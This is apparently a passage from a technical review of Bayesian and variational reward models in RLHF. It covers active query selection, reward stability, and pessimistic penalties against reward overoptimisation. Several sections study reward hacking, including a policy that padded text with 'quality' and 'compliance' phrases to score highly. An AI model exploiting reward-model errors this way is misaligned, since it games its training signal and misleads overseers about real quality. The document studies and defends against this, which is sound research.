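Chen and colleagues also tested the baseline with more data. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the spread between runs fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs. IMPEC used 300 queries in total, so the baseline needed about five times as many human answers.

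None of these tests isolates the value of the variational distribution. That would require running IMPEC with weight samples from another source, such as an ensemble or dropout masks, while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues also don't state the prior or the KL weight, and a different choice of either could lead to different queries.

### PreferenceEKF and its four rivals

Experiments with other uncertainty estimates on control tasks have had mixed results since the first large RLHF system. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward networks, drew many candidate pairs of clips, and requested comparisons for the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. In tests with simulated answers, random queries led to better performance on some tasks. They called their selection rule a crude approximation and thought the expected value of information would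 be a better criterion.

Zhou and Biyik provide the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for this purpose. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's weights as

w = w* + Az,

where z is a list of 200 numbers and A is a fixed matrix that translates them into changes to all the weights. To build A, they train the network on eight answers, save 200 of the weight settings it passes through, and find the main directions in which those settings vary. The last setting becomes w*. The method then keeps a Gaussian distribution over z, with a full covariance matrix of 200 × 200 entries.

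After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this Gaussian. It approximates the predicted preference p as a straight-line function of z near the current mean. If H is the slope of p, Σ the covariance of z, and V an assumed noise variance, the update for a single output is

K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V), new mean = old mean + K(y − p),

where y is 1 if the person prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise. The covariance shrinks at the same time. An unexpected answer moves the mean further than an expected one, and the update uses only the newest answer, so there is no need to retrain on the earlier ones.

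The width of the Gaussian again depends on hand-tuned settings. Zhou and Biyik set V to 0.07 to allow for mistaken answers, but an answer with a predicted probability of 50% has a variance of 0.25. In the one-weight example, one update with V = 0.25 gives a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.89, close to the exact values of 0.41 and 0.91. With V = 0.07, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.73, as if the person had given the same answer about three and a half times. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, which they chose by search.

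The four rivals were:

- DeepEnsemble, with five separately trained networks
- Dropout, with a 30% chance of switching off each unit
- Laplace, with a Gaussian over the whole reward network
- LLMCMC, which runs Markov chain sampling on the last layer

None of them fits a distribution over the weights by maximising an ELBO. Dropout comes closest because of its variational interpretation.

The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method received the eight initial answers and 60 more, and used information gain to choose its queries from a pool of 150,000. The Bradley-Terry model simulated the answers from the true rewards, and roughly 5–15% of the answers favoured the worse clip. Every method except the ensemble used 100 samples.

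Zhou and Biyik used the normalised area under each model's test log-likelihood curve to measure how quickly its predictions improved. In the following table, a positive difference in the first column means active queries did better than random ones. The last column compares active PreferenceEKF with the active version of each other model.

| Method | Active minus random | p-value | Lead of active PreferenceEKF |
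|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| DeepEnsemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| LLMCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its queries, while PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing. PreferenceEKF still learned faster than the ensemble. By these averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active queries, so a better way of fitting the reward model helped more in this setting than better queries did.

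PreferenceEKF kept its advantage when every method used five samples, so the number of samples does not explain it. In a scaling test with three runs per method, its average test log-likelihood with five samples was −0.22, equivalent to a typical probability of 80% for the correct answer. The ensemble scored −0.52, or 60%. Dropout scored −0.77, worse than the −0.69 from predicting 50% every time.

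Information gain was the only acquisition function with which active queries did at least roughly as well as random ones for all five methods. When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or predictive entropy instead, active queries did no better than random ones for PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC, the two methods that predicted best. The poor results for predictive entropy fit the previous section's argument against it.

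PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage is speed. A run with active queries took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for LLMCMC, and the ensemble took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF. Most of the difference arises because the other methods retrain on all the data after every answer. When Zhou and Biyik cut those methods' training steps to match PreferenceEKF's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, while LLMCMC still did well. PreferenceEKF had no such clear lead in the small calibration test described earlier.

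With real answers from a crowd of annotators, however, active queries did not beat random ones for any of the five methods, which limits the practical value of these gains. The differences between annotators discussed earlier may explain this result.

Better predictions also did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the reward models from active queries all reached similar returns, on par with or slightly below those from the true reward. These policies learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which limits how much any reward can change the outcome. Differences between reward models could have a larger effect on an agent that collects its own experience.

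*DUO* (2025) addresses two of the problems from the previous section: redundancy within a batch and queries that have little to do with the policy. The method takes candidate clips from recent versions of the policy, selects pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, and uses clustering to keep the selected pairs different from one another. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, it outperformed earlier RLHF methods with the same number of queries. Because it differed from those methods in its candidate pool, its scoring of pairs and the diversity of its batches, the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

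### Language models

Early results for language were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble whose members started from the same pretrained model and differed in the initial weights of the last layer. Active queries did no better than random ones. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its estimates of epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

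In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) identify another cause, the redundant queries that result from selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone. They also use an ensemble, made of small adapter networks on top of a language model. Selecting comparisons only by BALD, the information-gain rule, did no better than random selection on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

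Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score, which rewards prompts that are far from those already selected in the language model's feature space. With this term, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one dataset of human comparisons and 68% fewer on another. This is the best evidence here that uncertainty can help with real human answers, though only in combination with a diversity term.

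In this test, the algorithm only decided which existing answers to reveal. It could not generate a new pair to settle a particular question. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) let their agents do this in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 candidate answers, and the agent chose one of the 4,950 possible pairs to compare.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the pair:

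- Passive exploration takes two random answers from the language model, as ordinary RLHF does.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted rewards, using a reward model without uncertainty estimates.
- Infomax draws several reward functions and picks the pair whose preference probability varies most between them.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function and takes its favourite answer, then draws others until one has a different favourite. If this doesn't happen within a set number of attempts, it picks the second answer at random.

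Infomax and double Thompson sampling used uncertainty estimates from an epistemic neural network, which took the frozen language model's features as input. Agents submitted queries in batches of 32 and retrained after each batch. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano generate 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, used the reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, and computed how often that answer would beat an ordinary one from the same language model.

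Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer queries than the other three rules to reach high win rates. Its lead over infomax supports the earlier argument for policy relevance, because infomax may use queries on answers that are already clearly bad. The final test used only the top answer out of 100, so errors in scoring bad answers hardly mattered.

Like double Thompson sampling, Boltzmann exploration concentrates on promising answers, and it was the best rule Dwaracherla and colleagues found that did not use uncertainty estimates. Double Thompson sampling outperformed it, which is therefore evidence that uncertainty itself helps. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two agents also used different reward models.

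All the feedback came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. The simulator chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, using a single reward function. This removes the disagreement between people that may have cancelled the benefit of active queries in Zhou and Biyik's test with human feedback. Gemini Pro's size made the simulated preferences more complex than the agent's reward model could easily represent, but this difficulty is different from disagreement between people.

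In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) claim a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. Their algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. In experiments with Gemma language models, it used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They also project that one million labels would match one billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the measured range.

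Uncertainty-guided queries account for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues credit an epistemic neural network and information-directed exploration, but also a small positive amount added to each reinforcement signal. Learning online could also contribute, as it did in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

The next table compares the results of active and random queries. For Zhou and Biyik's simulated answers, the figures are differences in the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve.

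| Method | Uncertainty estimate | Answers | Gain over random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues' rule | Ensemble | Simulated | Mixed; worse on some tasks |
| IMPEC, Chen and colleagues | Gaussian over all weights | Simulated | 2 failed runs in 25 against 4; not significant |
| PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik | Gaussian over a weight subspace | Simulated | 0.01; not significant |
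| DeepEnsemble, Zhou and Biyik | Ensemble | Simulated | 0.12 |
| Laplace, Zhou and Biyik | Gaussian around the trained weights | Simulated | 0.04 |
| LLMCMC, Zhou and Biyik | Markov chain samples of the last layer | Simulated | 0.03 |
| Dropout, Zhou and Biyik | Dropout masks | Simulated | None |
| All five methods in Zhou and Biyik | As above | Human | None |
| BALD alone, Melo and colleagues | Ensemble of adapters | Human | None on TL;DR |
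| BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues | Ensemble of adapters | Human | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Double Thompson sampling, Dwaracherla and colleagues | Epistemic neural network | Simulated | Far fewer queries at high win rates |

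## Stability of the learned reward

Once the answers are in, a developer trains a policy on the learned reward, which has to be stable enough for that purpose. Researchers use the word "stable" for three different properties:

- **Agreement between runs:** training again with the same data and settings gives nearly the same reward.
- **Gradual change over rounds:** new answers change the reward by as much as their evidence justifies.
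- **Resistance to optimisation:** a policy that searches for high scores finds good behaviour instead of the reward model's errors.

A reward model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that scores answers only by length is the same in every run, but a policy can exploit it by padding its answers.

### Agreement between runs

Two runs can produce different rewards because they start from different random weights. In the facts-and-length example, this gave a − b a standard deviation of 1.41 across separately trained models. The KL term removes the dependence on starting weights by pulling the mean of every weight towards zero. The data don't constrain a − b, so its mean ends at zero in every run. Ordinary weight decay does the same for a single set of weights, so this benefit doesn't require a posterior.

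A KL term can also keep the gap between two rewards from growing indefinitely during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* proves this for its distribution over the preference probability. With a uniform prior and a KL weight of λ, the optimal predicted probability of the recorded preference is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), which is 67% for λ = 1 and 92% for λ = 0.1. Without the KL term, this probability would approach 100%, and two runs that stopped at different times would disagree about the scale of the reward. The paper presents the result as a guarantee against overoptimisation, but the limit applies to training pairs, and a policy can produce responses very different from those in the pairs.

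Averaging over weight samples smooths the reward. Suppose the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when some feature of an answer passes a threshold. If two ordinary training runs place the threshold at −0.05 and 0.05, their rewards differ by 1 for every answer in between. If each run instead learns a normal posterior centered on its threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average rewards differ by at most 0.08. Smoothing also reduces the reward a policy gains by pushing an answer just over the threshold.

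However, averaging over q covers only the variation that q includes. A mean-field q usually fits one of the posterior's many peaks, and another training run may fit a different one. An ensemble averages over such differences because its members start from different initial weights.

The size of the disagreement depends on what differs between the runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report a spread among ten identically configured reward models similar to the one in their earlier table. They attribute the spread to limited data and the randomness of training.

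The ten models share all their weights except those in their final linear heads. Banerjee and colleagues first trained a copy of the language model Gemma-2B-it with one linear head on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze everything else and trained all ten heads together for half a pass through the data. The heads saw the same comparisons in the same order, so their random starting values probably explain most of the disagreement. Fully separate runs would also learn different features and could disagree in other ways.

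Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether using variance estimates makes the trained policies more alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximised the reward minus log(π/π₀), where π is the policy's probability for its answer and π₀ is the starting policy's. The variance-aware version multiplied the log term by the variance of the ten heads' scores, so that the policy moved less where the heads disagreed. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method and scored them with a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward.

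| | Ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between the 80 policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The variance-aware policies were much more consistent, with no loss in average reward. Part of the effect may come from a heavier overall penalty, because the variances were mostly above 3 and the ordinary version used a factor of 1. A fairer control would give the ordinary version a constant factor equal to the average variance.

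The direct test of stability would be to train several variational reward models with different seeds and measure how much their mean reward differences vary. Nobody seems to have published this test. In the closest result, two of 25 runs failed with IMPEC, compared with six with the baseline, but IMPEC also changed the training data, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

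### Refitting or updating

When a new batch of answers arrives, a developer can refit q to all the answers so far, starting from the original prior. The alternative is to use the last round's distribution, q_old, as the prior for the new answers alone:

ELBO(q) = Σ_new E_q[ log σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) ] − KL( q ‖ q_old ).

With exact posteriors, the two procedures give identical results, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on whether the data arrive together or in parts.

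Updating takes less computation and limits how far the reward can move in one round. The KL divergence of the best new q from q_old is at most the expected loss of q_old on the new answers, by the same argument used earlier for wide networks. For a batch of 32 answers, the limit is 4.1 if the old model gave each recorded answer a probability of about 88%, and 22 if it gave each one 50%. A batch that the old model already predicted well therefore can't change it much.

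Errors arise when q_old is too narrow, because the next round treats its small variance as if earlier answers had justified it. In the earlier two-weight example, the first round of answers determined only a − b. The exact variance of a + b was 3.8, but the mean-field variance was 0.38. Suppose the mean of a + b is zero, and people now judge pairs in which one summary has both the extra fact and the extra words. Each batch of their answers is equivalent to a measurement of a + b = 3 with variance 0.5. The table shows the mean of a + b after each batch.

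| Batches | Refit on all answers | Last q as the next prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 2.23 |

Refitting works here even though q is still mean-field, because when the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the approximation gets the means right and only the variances wrong. Updating carries the wrong variances into the next fit, which makes its means wrong too. After three batches, the updated model is still behind where the refitted model was after one. Unlike the exact posterior, the updated model also depends on the order of the batches.

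Refitting is therefore the safer default as long as there are only thousands of comparisons. Using q_old as the prior and then refitting to all the answers is a mistake because it counts the old answers twice, and by the tenth round it counts the first batch ten times. Where speed matters and the developer updates q_old with only the new answers, a richer distribution reduces the error. For instance, the Kalman filter of Zhou and Biyik keeps the correlations between its variables. If people's preferences change over time, the developer has to give old answers less weight under either procedure.

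### Drawing new weights while the policy trains

A variational reward model learns a distribution over reward functions. If a new function were sampled each time an answer was scored, the same answer would get a different reward each time. The expected policy gradient would be the same as with the mean reward, because the gradient is linear in the reward. Resampling therefore adds noise without making the policy more cautious about uncertain answers.

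For the two items whose rewards have correlation 0.98 and a mean difference of 0.5, separate draws give the wrong order 36% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a shared draw. Sharing a draw across a whole batch of answers cancels the common offset, but each batch then trains the policy on a different reward function.

Averaging over a fixed set of draws for the whole round gives a reward that doesn't change between visits. The policy may learn to exploit errors that those draws happen to share, so it makes sense to replace the set between rounds. Keeping a single draw for an entire training run is a form of Thompson sampling, which is useful for finding new behaviour to ask people about but is a poor way to train the final policy.

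### Lower confidence bounds

Even a reward that is steady between runs and rounds has errors, and a policy in training will tend to find them. The usual way to use uncertainty against this is to replace the reward with a lower confidence bound,

r_low(x) = m(x) − k s(x),

where m(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled rewards and k sets the degree of caution. If one answer has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3, and another has 2.5 and 1.5, the bound with k = 1 is 1.7 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The more certain answer wins despite its lower mean.

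Best-of-n sampling is the simplest setting that shows the effect. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 99% of the answers are familiar, with true rewards drawn from N(0, 1), and that the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1% are odd answers with a true reward of −3. Their mean scores are drawn from N(0, 3²), and the model correctly assigns each a standard deviation of 3. The table gives the average true reward of the chosen answer.

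| Answers per prompt | No penalty | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | −1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | −3.0 | −0.7 | 3.5 |

Without a penalty, choosing from more answers helps at first and then does harm, which is the usual pattern of reward overoptimisation. A k of 1 works for 1,000 answers but fails for 10,000, so the right k depends on the size of the search. A large k also excludes some excellent answers because they are unusual, a drawback this example leaves out.

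The standard deviation used in the penalty should also exclude uncertainty about any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, since that offset doesn't affect which answer is better. If the offset is independent of everything else, it adds the same amount to every answer's variance. This doesn't change the ranking under a penalty proportional to the variance, but it can under a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. For example, two answers with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 differ by 0.8, but adding an offset with variance 4 reduces the difference to 0.23, so the penalty loses most of its effect on the choice between them. Measuring each sampled reward relative to a reference answer, as described earlier, cancels the offset.

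The variance-weighted term of Banerjee and colleagues is another kind of pessimism. If two answers have equal mean rewards and equal starting probabilities, but reward variances of 1 and 4, the best policy under their objective picks the more certain answer 74% of the time. Their paper gives a different, incorrect solution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π₀ exp(R/(βσ²)), where π₀ is its starting probability, R its mean reward, σ² the variance of that reward and β a constant. That formula would favour the uncertain answer if both rewards were negative, so adding a constant to all rewards could reverse the policy's choice. The error comes from dividing the objective by a variance that differs between answers.

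### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n sampling

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested both penalties on language models. They trained an ordinary reward model with LoRA adapters, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. They treated the reward as a linear function of those weights, which gives each answer a Gaussian distribution over rewards, centred on the ordinary model's score.

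The researchers used an existing reward model with 7 billion weights, trained on human preferences, as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers from a language model with 1.4 billion weights, then trained a smaller reward model, with 70 million weights, on those labels. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 12,500 answers, used the small model to choose among various numbers of them, and scored the choices with the gold model.

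Without a penalty, the gold score rose with the number of answers and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Yang and colleagues report that the Laplace penalties helped considerably. The penalty grew with the number of answers, which suggests that answers with extreme scores often had uncertain rewards. Penalties based on the variance performed about as well as those based on the standard deviation, and perhaps slightly better. An ensemble without any penalty also did much better than a single model.

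They also combined the two methods by fitting a Laplace approximation to every ensemble member. They computed the variance of the combined reward as the sum of the members' variances divided by the square of the number of members. The penalty therefore doesn't account for disagreement between the members' scores, which an ensemble is useful for measuring. For example, five members with variance 1 each give a combined variance of 0.2 whether their scores are identical or far apart.

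The study supports the use of a weight posterior against overoptimisation, but its posterior is a Laplace posterior over adapters, not a variational one. Best-of-n is also a limited form of search, because it can only choose among answers that the original language model writes. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from that model. In an example from the same paper, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model repeated phrases about "quality" and "compliance". The reward model scored this text 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

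### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses variational inference more directly. Its model, BNRM, computes the reward as

r(x) = Σ θ_k(x) Φ_k,

summed over 1,024 factors. Here θ_k(x) is how strongly answer x activates factor k, and Φ_k is the weight of that factor in every reward. Both are non-negative, and priors encourage most of them to be close to zero.

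θ and Φ each have a Weibull variational distribution, which covers only positive numbers. A language model takes the answer as input and outputs the distribution of θ, while Φ has a single distribution for the whole dataset. Only Φ has the kind of uncertainty that a weight posterior represents, because the language model's weights are fixed.

BNRM averages its loss over comparisons and multiplies the KL terms for both Φ and θ by 0.00001. With 40,000 comparisons, the proper weight for Φ is 1/40,000, or 0.000025, so the chosen value is not far off. The proper weight for θ is about 1 because each answer has its own θ, so at the chosen value the prior on θ has almost no influence.

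With those 40,000 comparisons and Gemma-2B-it as the language model, BNRM predicted preferences better than the other methods. InfoRM, in the table, is meant to compress irrelevant features out of the reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 71.2% |
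| BNRM | 74.2% | 72.5% |

In a best-of-n test with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 answers each, a separate gold reward model scored the ordinary model's choices lower as n grew, but not BNRM's. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version trained by reinforcement learning against BNRM. The trained version won 51% of the time and lost 31%, though its loss rate was 42% with one expert and 20% with the other.

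Benchmark scores after reinforcement learning support BNRM less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. The paper reports average gains over the starting model of 12.2 points for one policy and 6.6 for another, but the individual scores in the same table average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. More than half of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark. For the second policy, four of the five other reward models have higher averages than BNRM.

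It is doubtful that uncertainty explains BNRM's successes. The published method does not penalize uncertain rewards, so any benefit must come through the scores themselves. Cutting the KL weight to a tenth left the RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, which suggests that the non-negative structure is a more likely cause than the prior. BNRM was also trained with five times the learning rate of the ordinary models. An informative control would keep the structure and learning rate but give θ and Φ fixed values.

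The paper also claims that seven types of factor, such as one for safety refusals, recur across all the runs, models and datasets tried, but its table shows only four of them in every setting. The recurrence is some evidence that the model learns similar concepts each time, though similar concepts can still give different scores.

### Should uncertainty raise or lower the reward?

All these penalties are based on the assumption that uncertainty should count against an answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that a similar derivation can give the opposite sign. They start from the usual objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. When the reward r is known, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ e^(r/β).

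If r is uncertain, one can average e^(r/β) over its distribution. The result is the same as if the answer had a certain reward of

r_high = β log E[ e^(r/β) ],

which for a Gaussian equals m + s²/(2β). An exponential average gives most of its weight to the highest possible rewards, so uncertainty makes the answer more attractive.

The alternative imagines an adversary who replaces the distribution of the reward with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The worst case is

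r_low = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ],

which for a Gaussian equals m − s²/(2β).

For a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and with β = 0.1, the correction is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The optimistic rule, marginalising, gives an effective reward of 2.25, and the pessimistic rule gives −0.25. Compared with an answer whose reward is known to be 1, the optimistic rule multiplies the uncertain answer's odds by about 270,000, and the pessimistic rule divides them by the same number.

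The optimistic rule rests on the premise that the distribution is correct and that e^(r/β) is the quantity to average. The pessimistic rule allows for the possibility that the distribution is wrong in whichever direction does the most harm. Hahami and colleagues recommend pessimism against reward hacking, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

Trusting the distribution doesn't by itself imply optimism. The original objective is linear in the reward, so someone who wants the highest expected value should use the mean, which is 1. The optimistic result depends on averaging exponentials, a choice Hahami and colleagues take from earlier work that treats control as probabilistic inference.

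Their pessimistic formula connects several rules that researchers had introduced separately. It approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and its lowest score as β shrinks. For a Gaussian, it exactly equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For other distributions, this Gaussian version can give a score that is too low. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score an answer 1 and two score it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the Gaussian version gives −2.96, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, which contain too little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five members, with a typical relative error of 71%.

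They also present 1/(2β) as a principled replacement for a hand-tuned penalty. Using it removes one setting, but they acknowledge that the policy's KL coefficient and the adversary's need not be equal. In a variational model, the reward's variance also depends on the KL weight used in training, so a developer who tunes that weight is still tuning the penalty.

Uncertainty may well need to raise the reward during feedback collection and lower it when training the final policy. During collection, a person will judge the uncertain answer. If it turns out to be bad, it has used up one comparison but corrected an error that a policy could otherwise have exploited. A pessimistic policy would avoid such answers, so nobody would compare them and the uncertainty would remain. In final training, nobody checks each answer before the policy learns from it, so the policy learns to repeat overrated answers.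 A developer could therefore use an optimistic reward or Thompson sampling to generate candidates for comparison, then train the released policy on a pessimistic reward.

### Errors that every sample shares

A penalty based on disagreement does not correct an error that all the sampled reward functions share. In the best-of-n example, suppose the odd answers have the same scores but a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3. With k = 2, the penalty is then only 0.6, and with 10,000 answers per prompt the average true reward of the chosen answer is −3.0, the same as with no penalty.

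Shared errors can come from a narrow q, from frozen features that can't distinguish a genuine citation from an invented one, or from a Bradley-Terry model that misdescribes how people answer. They can also arise when people consistently reward something superficial, such as length. Suppose the comparisons imply that 100 extra words add 0.80 points to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding 500 words then raises the mean reward by 4.0 and the standard deviation by at most 0.1, so a penalty with k = 2 still leaves a gain of at least 3.8. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the standard deviation without correcting the error.

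Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because a policy can exploit errors that the members share. Banerjee and colleagues used ten heads on one frozen network, which have more in common than the members of most ensembles. Their theory assumes that every reward estimate is correct on average, which rules out shared errors. In some of their experiments, this assumption held by construction, because a language model gave a range of scores for each answer and the midpoint counted as the true reward.

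Changing what the model can learn sometimes reduces errors that penalising uncertainty cannot. On a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. BNRM reduced this shared error without penalising uncertainty.

New human judgements of an optimised policy's answers, the test recommended earlier, can reveal the remaining errors that the reward model's samples share. If the model predicts with near certainty that people will prefer these answers to the starting policy's, but people choose them only half the time, the reward is wrong even if the samples agree closely.
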